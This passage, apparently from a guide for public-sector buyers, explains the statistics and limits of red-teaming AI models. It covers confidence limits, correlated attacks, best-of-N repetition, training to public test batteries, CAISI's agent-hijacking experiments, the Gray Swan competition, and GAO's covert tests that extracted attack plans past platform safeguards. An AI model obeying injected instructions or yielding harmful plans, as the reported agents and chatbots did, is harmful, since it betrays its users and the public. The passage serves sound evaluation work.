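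Perspective gives text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the people who labelled the training data could call a comment toxic if it met either half of this definition, so the classifier learned a broader concept of toxicity than the published one. Jigsaw trained it on 38 million records in 18 languages but didn't document who the labellers were, so outsiders can measure its biases but can't trace where they came from.

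Many of the classifier's errors come from reacting to words without their context. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Researchers later found that the classifier disproportionately flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs. It also flags replies that argue against hate speech and misses hatred that contains no obvious slur. A document assistant that accurately quoted the abuse in a harassment complaint could fail for the same reason. Errors also vary by language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

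Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. This is especially serious for chatbots, because abuse in the third paragraph of a long reply would not have affected the score unless the tester had split the reply into pieces.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving users a fixed version to return to. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, even though their replies had not changed. Some developers had also used Perspective to filter their training data, so their models may have learned to produce the kinds of toxic text that Perspective misses, and then scored well because Perspective was also the grader.

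Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but it will shut down at the end of the month, and nobody will then be able to rerun a test that depends on it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the company stopped considering requests for access in February and won't help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers can use the archive to study old results, but not to grade a new model's replies.

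The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, treats swearing as toxic regardless of intent. OpenAI's moderation tool is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the tool's name, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let testers define harm, so two testers can get different scores from the same classifier. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and clear documentation of what it measures and where it stops being valid.

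A department that tests for toxicity should therefore choose a classifier it can download and keep, and record the version, the definition of toxicity and the cutoff. It should also store the model's full replies and any human labels, so that if it has to replace the classifier, it can grade both old and new replies with the replacement.

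## What does a high pass rate prove statistically?

A model that passes every attack in a battery can still have a true failure rate above zero, even if people have checked every verdict to rule out the judge's errors, because the testers tried only some of the possible attacks and the model's replies were partly random. Testers can calculate a statistical upper limit on that rate if each attack was an independent trial and the attacks were a random sample of the kind the buyer worries about. Most batteries meet neither condition, so this calculation usually makes a model look better tested than it is.

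### What zero failures rule out

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, it passes one attack with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the limit is about 3/*n*. Drug regulators use the same shortcut when nobody in a trial has had a given side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, calls it the rule of 3 and stresses that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in the trial.

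If a model passes all 1,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot that received 100,000 prompts of the tested kind every day would fail 300 times a day. The same result is also compatible with a model that never fails.

"95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing the whole test, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the limit. The difference matters when a buyer tests many models. If ten models all fail 0.3% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets through 1,000 attacks without a failure. A vendor can get the same advantage by running ten test batteries and publishing the best result.

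The number of trials needed rises quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls:

| Highest failure rate the buyer will accept | Independent attacks needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Each failure raises the limit. One failure in 1,000 attacks raises it from 0.3% to 0.47%, and 30 failures, a 97% pass rate, raise it to about 4%.

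Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures. Suppose a buyer thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. If the model then passes 520 attacks (the number of requests in AdvBench, a widely used public set) without a failure, the chance that the true rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of the higher rate would fall only to about 44%, so the buyer would learn very little.

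Kaur calculates that for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, does not claim to know which harms are that rare. But if help with a biological weapon is one of them, the buyer needs a different kind of evidence, not more tests.

Improving an attack can provide more evidence about a model's safety than adding prompts to a test battery. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model resists it, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive battery meant to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. An attack that breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a particular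 model is safe. Kaur's figures are illustrative, and a real buyer would have to measure how well an attack separates safe models from unsafe ones.

### Why 5,000 attacks can count as 196

Putting one request into several attack templates provides less information about a model than testing the same number of requests on different subjects. If a model refuses to explain how to forge a document when the request comes as a story, it will probably also refuse when the request comes as a role-play.

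Let *m* be the number of attacks on one forbidden goal, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the results of any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that they are unrelated, and 1 means that the attacks on a goal all succeed or all fail together. The variance of the number of failures is the sum of *m* individual variances, each *p*(1 − *p*), and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *ρp*(1 − *p*):

variance = *mp*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

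The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives this proof for repeated answers from language models, but survey statisticians have used the formula since the 1960s. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

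Consider a battery with 100 goals, 50 templates for each goal and a correlation of 0.5 within each goal. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 trials are worth about 196 independent ones. The limit after a clean result rises from 0.06% to about 1.5%. Other correlations give very different answers:

| Correlation within a goal | Design effect | Effective trials | Limit after zero failures |
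|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 847 | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 3.0% |

This calculation is approximate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) cautions that an effective sample size matches the variance only to a first approximation and can't exactly replace *n* in a guarantee. If every reply passes, the tester can't estimate the correlation from that test and has to use results from weaker models or earlier tests. The calculation also ignores similarities across goals. A role-play template that works on one goal will probably work on others, so 50 templates are a small sample of the ways to ask.

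Correlation between answers can greatly reduce the information a real test provides. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as about 407 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing evaluation results, cites earlier work in which the correct standard error was more than three times the usual one, so the test had less than a ninth of the information its size suggested.

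With a total of 5,000 responses, a buyer can get a much lower limit by testing more goals. If the correlation is still 0.5, 1,000 goals with five templates each are equivalent to about 1,667 independent trials, and the limit falls to 0.18%. But the test then includes only five attacks per goal, so it provides less evidence about whether a determined attacker could achieve any particular one.

### Attackers who keep trying

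If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack that works once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. The confidence limit comes from the same formula, so after a clean test of *n* attacks, the buyer still can't rule out a failure rate at which an attacker with *n* tries would succeed 95% of the time. To show that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the buyer would need about 58,000 clean, independent trials.

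In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of simply repeating a request. They sent 50 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small version of Meta's Llama 2, and none succeeded in the baseline test. They then sent each request 100 times at their software's default randomness setting, and their language-model judge found at least one successful reply for half of the requests. The two results are compatible, since zero successes in 50 trials only rules out a success rate above 5.8%.

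The true share may be lower than half, because repeated tries also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. The experiment does show that a model can score perfectly on single tries and still fail when the tries are simply repeated.

The average failure rate isn't enough to predict what happens over many tries. Imagine two models that each pass on 99% of responses. The first fails 1% of the time on every goal. The second always fails on one goal in a hundred and never on the rest. If an attacker makes 500 tries at each goal, the first model will fail at least once on more than 99% of the goals, and the second on only 1%.

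Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, argues that a developer can fix failures on a known set of tasks but has much more trouble with failures that appear in different places on each run. The researchers recommend running every task several times and reporting how much its results vary, which would distinguish the two imaginary models.

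Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each goal its own chance of success per try and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals that an attacker has not achieved then shrinks in a predictable way as the number of tries rises from *n* to *N*:

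share left at *N* ≈ share left at *n* × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

The tester estimates *α* from how the successes are spread across goals. *α* is smaller when many goals have a near-zero chance of success. Suppose an attacker has achieved 40% of goals after 100 tries at each, and *α* is 0.3. After 1,000 tries, the share of goals not yet achieved is about 60% × 0.5 = 30%, so the attacker will have achieved about 70%.

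Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict the attack success rate after 1,000, for three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into the formula for repeated tries, had an average error of 12 points. It errs because it assigns zero chance of success to any goal with no successes in 100 tries. In one test, the true rate was 92.6%, the simpler method predicted 77.2% and Feng and colleagues' method predicted 89.4%.

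The best attack can also change with the number of tries. An attack that randomly alters the letters in a request did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Testers who choose attacks by their success on a single try could therefore leave out the one that works best over many tries.

Feng and colleagues' predictions apply only if the mix of goals, attacks and judge stays the same. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes the underlying pattern, in which success follows a clean power law. The method seems useful for estimating the results of ten times as many tries, but it has much less support for estimating the results of a million tries.

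### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A related problem is that a developer may test 1,000 prompts and then serve millions of different ones, including some far more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a study mainly by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict how dangerous the worst of those prompts would be.

Their method starts with the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour. A prompt that has drawn only refusals might still have a chance of one in 10,000. Testers can estimate this by sampling many replies, or can calculate the probability of one specific harmful reply directly from the model's numbers. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score:

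score = −log(−log *p*)

The researchers found that the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

When researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the share was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. If the forecast is 1%, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. A developer can use such forecasts to recognize that a clean test is misleading, but they are too rough to show that a model meets a contract's limit.

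Most of these experiments used the probability of a specific harmful reply, which buyers of a closed model may be unable to see. Estimating it by sampling replies takes much more computation. Jones and colleagues also assumed that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

### This battery, or all attacks like it?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two measures that many test results do not separate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. In red-teaming, the equivalents are the pass rate on one battery of attacks and the pass rate on all attacks of the same kind.

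A tester who runs the same 200 attacks thousands of times will have almost no doubt about how the model handles them, but plenty about how it handles the wider population of attacks, because those 200 are the only examples tested. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

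The figure a buyer needs depends on the decision. If a contract requires a 95% pass rate on a named test battery, the narrow error bars for that battery are appropriate. An official judging whether the model will resist other attacks of the same type needs the estimate for that wider group of attacks, which has wider error bars.

Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, if *c* is the chance of a correct answer, then:

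log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)) = *a* − *d*

Here *a* is the language model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The method treats each difficulty as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates the distribution's spread. The evaluator can then work out how much the score would probably change with a new set of questions. NIST tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. The method gave similar scores to simpler methods and narrower error bars, but it relies on more assumptions.

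The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, a distinction that an average doesn't show. On two sets of reasoning problems, the tested models scored about 83% on average. On the set involving tables of data, they answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the set involving logical arguments, their answers to the same question varied more. In a red-teaming battery, the same analysis could show whether a model has a few fixed weaknesses or fails unpredictably.

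NIST used tests of knowledge and reasoning, though, where models make plenty of mistakes. A battery with almost no failures contains little information about which attacks are hard to resist, so a mixed model's estimates would depend heavily on its assumptions. The estimates would also apply only to the kinds of attacks sampled, so a mixed model fitted to role-play and translation attacks can't estimate how a language model will handle instructions hidden in a document.

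### When can a buyer compare two success rates?

Suppose one vendor reports an attack success rate of 10% and another reports 30%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for concluding anything from the difference. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would break this condition, however many patients took part. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each test accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

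In one published jailbreak study, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. But the established attack got one reply per request, while the new one got 392 and was counted as successful if any one of them worked. With a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 replies would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The gap therefore couldn't show that the new attack was better.

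Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft also sent 160 requests unchanged, 50 times each, with the randomness of the replies set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful jailbreak. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, which used a different judge, had reported 88% for the best method. Much of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks may therefore come from the number of tries.

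Problems with the requests weakened both results. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in a category for political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. The test counts an answer as a successful attack even when the model was right to give it.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a test's rules can also reverse the ranking of attacks. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewords requests beat one that uses nested fictional scenes by 32 percentage points. The team then limited both attacks to five replies per request, which cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one. With that limit, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points.

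To compare vendors' models fairly, a buyer needs to test each one in the configuration it would run in, with the same forbidden goals, the same number of tries and the same rule for counting success. The judge's error rates also have to be similar for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing these choices down beforehand as a *probabilistic threat model*, which defines what counts as success, which goals attackers are likely to have, and what resources and information they can use. None of this applies to red-teaming done only to find examples, because one confirmed leak proves that the system can leak, whatever the success rate.

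### What formal certificates guarantee

Some researchers prove probabilistic guarantees about language models and call them certificates. A certificate's value depends on which prompts it covers. It is different from certification by an independent body, although such a body could use it as evidence.

The narrowest kind of bound covers a single prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on the chance that one fixed prompt produces a harmful reply. They can't add up the probability of every harmful reply, because a model that chooses from 100,000 word fragments at each step has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 fragments. Their method instead searches for the replies most likely to be harmful and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The true chance of harm is at least this sum.

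The result is a guaranteed lower bound on the danger, so it can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. For an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues sample replies and calculate a confidence interval. They use a stricter, two-sided version of the limit for zero failures, which gives 0.37% instead of 0.3% for 1,000 samples with no harmful replies. Both bounds also assume that the classifier or person judging the replies correctly identifies the harmful ones.

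Other certificates cover a distribution of prompts, which is a stated set of prompts and the probability of drawing each one. *Lumos* (2025) reports results for ten prompts, each combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks. For a small Llama model, the median certificate put the chance of a safe reply between 57% and 100%. For one prompt, the certified chance of a safe reply from a small model made by the Chinese company Alibaba was at most 21%. A valid certificate can therefore show that a model is unsafe, or give a range too wide to be useful.

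*BEAVER* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its software calculates firm bounds for each prompt, then uses a random sample of prompts to draw conclusions about the whole distribution. With 300 prompts per task, it established with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the hostile situations in a privacy test were risky for each of five models. This result is more informative than an attack success rate alone because it includes the distribution and the confidence level.

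All such guarantees assume that the prompts are a random sample. If *f*(*x*) is the chance that prompt *x* causes a failure, the sample puts a limit on the average of *f*(*x*) over the distribution it came from. An attacker looks for the prompt with the highest *f*(*x*), and a limit on the average constrains that maximum very little.

If 50 of 100,000 equally likely attacks always work and the rest never do, the failure rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 1,000 attacks has about a 61% chance of containing none of the 50, and it would then be correct to certify that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But anyone who knew one of the 50 would still succeed every time.

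A certificate is better suited to a benefits chatbot's ordinary users, who aren't trying to break it. A department could test prompts drawn at random from a pilot and calculate a valid upper limit on how often the chatbot gives wrong answers to people like those in the pilot. For an agent on a classified network, the department could add more kinds of attack to the test distribution, but a foreign intelligence service could still use one the department had left out.

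## What do attackers find that a fixed battery misses?

A fixed battery contains only the attacks its writers knew about, while an attacker can invent new ones. In one US government experiment, an AI agent resisted the best older attack 89% of the time but the best new attack only 19% of the time. To learn how a model copes with new attacks, a buyer has to let someone try to invent them.

### Measuring coverage

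Coverage is the share of relevant attacks that a battery includes. Nobody has a complete list of attacks, so testers draw up a list of their own and measure how much of it the battery covers. They can count several things, and each count can mislead:

| What testers count | What they might report | What the count can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Number of forbidden goals in each category | The list may lack a category the buyer needs, such as leaks between claimants' files |
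| Template families | Number of distinct ways of disguising a request | One family may supply most of the prompts |
| Languages | Share of attacks in each language | Translated prompts may not read like a native speaker's |
| Turns | Share of attacks that take several messages | A scripted conversation doesn't react to the model's replies |
| Novelty | Share of attacks that follow no published pattern | An attack stops being new once the developer has seen it |

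Template families show how a simple count can go wrong. Suppose a battery uses ten families, but 82% of its prompts are role-play and each of the other nine families supplies 2%. Ecologists have a formula for the same problem in counting species, which gives the number of equally common families that would be just as varied. If *s* is each family's share of the prompts:

effective number of families = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

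Here the answer is 1 ÷ (0.82² + 9 × 0.02²), or about 1.5. The vendor could truthfully advertise ten families, but the battery is only slightly more varied than one that uses role-play alone.

A fixed battery can also miss weaknesses that appear only when certain options are combined. With 12 harm categories, 8 template families, 6 languages and a choice between one message and several, there are 1,152 possible combinations. A battery of 12 prompts could include every category, family, language and length at least once, yet cover only about 1% of the combinations. A model might refuse fraud requests in English and translated requests about weapons, but comply with a translated fraud request that builds up over several messages. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of options, which would take at least 96 prompts here and could still miss a weakness that appears only when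 three options are combined.

Some researchers define coverage by what an attack finds. The adaptive search that Wei and colleagues ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to meet a minimum on this measure:

coverage = categories with at least one serious failure ÷ all categories

Coverage, measured as the share of categories in which an attack succeeds, can guide a search for attacks. It is less useful for judging a model, because a score of zero could mean either that the model is perfectly safe or that the attacker was incompetent. A buyer who sees "100% coverage" in a report needs to ask whether the testers broke the model in every category or only tried every category.

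Novelty is the hardest of these to measure, since someone has to decide whether an attack is new or an old one in different words. Wei and colleagues confirmed 47 vulnerabilities and counted 12 of them as new attack patterns. By that count, the other 35 used known patterns, so a good battery of known attacks could have found many of them. It would have been much less likely to find the 12 new ones.

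### Why nobody can list every attack

Suppose an attacker writes a request with 20 phrases and can think of five natural ways to word each one. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions of one request. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 3,000 years. In a conversation of five such messages, the number rises to about 8 × 10⁶⁹, not counting changes to the language or the story around the request.

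Most of these versions would probably draw similar replies, so testers don't need to try them all. Testers of ordinary software group inputs that the program treats alike, then try a few from each group. They can often work out the groups by reading the code. A language model has no readable rules about which requests to refuse, so nobody knows in advance which changes in wording will matter.

Attackers can also use facts that no public battery contains. Someone attacking a department's document assistant might mention a real project, imitate a real manager's writing style or copy the layout of an internal form. A tester could write such attacks for one department, but those attacks would be of little use for comparing models across the market.

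A fixed battery also goes out of date. Wei and colleagues point out that it covers the behaviour people knew about when they built it, while models, policies and attacks keep changing.

### Training to the test

If a battery's prompts are public, a developer can add them to a model's safety training, with refusals as the correct answers. The model's pass rate will then rise, but a buyer can't tell from the score what the model learned. It may have learned to recognise the harm behind the prompts, in which case it should also refuse other harmful requests. Or it may have learned to recognise only the wording of those prompts, so the score would no longer reflect how well it refuses harmful requests in general.

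A developer can train a model on public jailbreak prompts without acting in bad faith. Many real attackers copy published jailbreaks, so a developer should teach the model to resist them. The prompts also circulate online, and a developer who collects text from the internet may train on them by accident.

A buyer can check for the problem by also testing the model on a private battery, written by the same people and in the same way as the public one. Suppose a model passes 98% of 1,000 public prompts and 90% of 1,000 private ones. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error on the eight-point gap would be about two points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. AILuminate has public and private sets of equal size, which would allow this comparison.

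A small gap between public and private scores is weak reassurance if both sets of prompts use the same templates, because a model that has learned to spot those templates will do well on both. The buyer can make the test harder by using templates the developer hasn't seen, and harder still by letting an attacker look for new approaches. Wei and colleagues argue that novelty and coverage get too little attention in many evaluations for readers to tell broad improvement from overfitting to a known set of tests.

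Private prompts may not stay private. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer has to send the prompts there to test it. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep them or train on them, but the buyer may find it hard to check that the vendor complied. The buyer could therefore replace part of the battery before every test and keep the rest to compare results over time.

### New attacks on an agent that resisted old ones

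CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes the agent hijacking resistance experiment that produced the 89% and 19% figures. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo, a public set of hijacking tests from ETH Zurich.

Each AgentDojo test gives the agent a legitimate task and places hostile instructions in something it will read while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The tests run in simulations of an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank.

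CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and extending it. They added tasks that an attacker might want an agent to do, including running a malicious program, copying out large amounts of a user's data and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent often carried out these tasks. An evaluator could have run every original AgentDojo test without discovering this.

CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks in the office workspace and measured the success rate on held-out tasks, so that tailoring an attack to the development tasks would not inflate the result.

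The strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had developed them only in the workspace. A real attacker might therefore succeed without knowing much about the system a department has built around the model.

The 11% figure correctly measured how well the older attacks worked, but a buyer could easily have mistaken it for a measure of the model's resistance to hijacking in general. The new version of Claude resisted the previously tested attacks much better than the version before it, so a buyer who compared the two on the old battery might have expected similar progress against new attacks. The experiment doesn't show that Anthropic trained on AgentDojo, because a model that had simply become better at resisting familiar attacks could produce the same results.

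Buyers cannot use the 70-point difference to correct other scores, because the model is now two years old, the settings were simulated, and 81% is the result for the best new attack rather than the average one. Using the best attack's result is reasonable, since a determined attacker would use that attack too. But a newer model might do much better or fail in another way, so a buyer has to repeat the exercise on the configuration it plans to use.

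CAISI also found that an average across tasks can conceal the most serious risks. It tested five things an attacker might make the agent do, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, or 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The agent often ran a malicious program, which is worse than the average suggests because an attacker who can run programs on a user's computer can do many other things. It stole large amounts of data much less often, but one success could be disastrous for a department.

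Other research on adaptive attacks also generally shows that defences which stop known attacks often do much worse against attackers who study those defences.

### The Gray Swan competition

The hijacking experiment tested one model with a small group of attackers. The security company Gray Swan later ran a much larger public competition, which it analysed with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

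On its own, this shows only that no model was immune. If the participants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000. A model that failed only once would have a pass rate above 99.99% and still count as successfully attacked. The number of attempts that succeeded is more useful for choosing a model, and it differed sharply between models. The more capable models weren't consistently harder to hijack, so a buyer can't assume that the best model for the work is also the safest.

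These success rates are also hard to interpret because competition participants choose what to try and learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't a random sample. A low rate could mean that a model was very resistant or that participants made many weak attempts. Comparisons between models are fairer if similar people put similar effort into attacking each one.

After the competition, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models and in other situations. Some families of attacks worked widely, possibly because models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks carried over more readily from resistant models to less resistant ones than the other way around.

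This finding could help a buyer who can run only one round of adaptive testing. Attacks developed against the most resistant candidate have a good chance of exposing weaknesses in the others. If the testers develop their attacks on a weak model and then run them on all the candidates, the strongest model may look safer than it is, because nobody has tried to find its particular weaknesses.

CAISI plans to use the competition data, including the participants' strategies, to improve its tests. A battery built from such attacks should be much harder to pass than one built from old jailbreaks. But once developers train their models to resist these attacks, the new battery will have the same limitation as the old one.

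### How long does an expert need?

No model in the competition resisted every attack, so a buyer may learn more by asking how much effort a successful attack takes. One measure is expert time, the number of hours skilled people need to get past a system's safeguards and achieve a stated goal.

The time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard is easier to relate to real attackers than a pass rate is. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot from a benefits chatbot may give up after ten minutes, while a foreign intelligence service could assign ten people to attack an agent for a year, or about 20,000 working hours. A safeguard that takes an expert 40 hours to defeat would probably stop the first attacker and barely delay the second. Vendors also can't increase the expert time by adding thousands of weak prompts to a battery, as they can with a pass rate.

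Testers need to include experts who fail to break the system, because leaving them out would make it look weaker than it is. If an expert gives up after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours". Suppose ten experts each work on a system for 40 hours and none succeeds. If successes occur at a constant average rate, testers can be 95% confident that the average time per success is above about 133 hours. That assumption is doubtful, because experts learn as they go and may all share the same blind spot. But even if it held, 400 hours of failure couldn't establish that the system would withstand 20,000 hours of attack.

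The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on who the experts are. If one team needs 12 hours, a better team might need only one. If an expert spends weeks finding a jailbreak and then publishes it, other people can copy it in a few minutes. A department therefore needs to know how quickly the operator would notice and block a published jailbreak, as well as how long it took to find.

### GAO's covert tests

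GAO covertly tested the four most-used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with a specific goal, and recorded how long the attackers took. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how the investigators worked.

GAO consulted experts to choose two scenarios: a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the four platforms A to D in its report.

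The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained each plan in less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary for many reasons, including the topic and the user's experience, so 12 hours is not a general estimate of how long an expert would need.

The investigators then checked whether the plans would work, though only the parts they could verify safely. They did their own research, visited sites and asked experts, including a bomb squad commander from a large city's fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO judged all four plans sufficient to carry out an attack, though they contained mistakes. One had roads in the wrong places (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms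 to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026).

These checks went well beyond an ordinary automated battery because GAO's investigators and experts could consider what a person would end up with.

### How good scores and a failed outcome can coexist

One company counted the replies to GAO's 300-odd prompts as roughly one-third harmless answers, one-third refusals and one-third redirections, which would give a pass rate of nearly 100%. But FedScoop quoted Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, as telling an interviewer that the investigators had got the information they wanted, so "those safeguards didn't work".

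Both accounts can be accurate, because the company classified individual replies, while GAO asked whether the replies together would help someone carry out an attack. GAO hasn't published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the safe-looking replies led to a workable plan, but it could have happened in several ways.

An attacker may have needed only a few harmful replies. Suppose a plan needs ten pieces of information and the attacker gets each one in a separate reply. If the other 290 replies are safe, the pass rate per reply is 96.7%, yet the attacker has the whole plan. The company gave only rough thirds, so rounding could have hidden a handful of harmful replies.

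The harmful result may also have come from replies that were harmless individually. Security officials who work with classified records call this the aggregation problem. For example, an employee who isn't cleared to know where a secret project is based could ask a document assistant which airport a team usually flies to, which local firm repairs its vehicles and which month it moved offices. Each answer might be unclassified, but together they could reveal the location. A judge that saw only one answer at a time would have no reason to mark any of them as a failure.

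Redirections can leak information too. A model may decline to give instructions but explain the general principles, or offer a safer version of the task that shares most of its steps with the dangerous one. Even a refusal can help an attacker by showing which wording to change. The attacker then tries again, and the earlier refusal still counts as a success for the model.

Adding more prompts of the same kind to the battery wouldn't solve this problem, because testers need to score whole campaigns when attackers can hold long conversations. They would set a goal and a budget of hours, prompts and accounts, let an attacker work until they reach the goal or use up the budget, and have an expert judge everything the attacker collected. The result would be the share of campaigns in which the attacker failed. By that measure, the platforms passed none of GAO's four tests.

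To show with 95% confidence that attackers like GAO's would succeed less than 5% of the time, a buyer would need 59 independent campaigns without a success. At 12 hours each, that is about 700 hours of work, plus the cost of experts to judge the results. Attacker models could run many of the conversations more cheaply, leaving people to concentrate on the campaigns that came closest to succeeding. But the buyer would first need evidence that these models were about as capable as the human attackers it was worried about.

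### The companies' objections and the limits of the tests

The four companies gave mixed responses to GAO's findings. Mascaro reports that Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful material by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's results. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

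Google's objection is a good reason not to judge today's products by the tests. Developers have changed their models and safeguards since the spring, and an attack that worked in April may fail in December. But the investigators used common techniques, and GAO hasn't shown whether the newer products would withstand a new attempt. A buyer would need to test the current version to find out whether the changes solved the problem.

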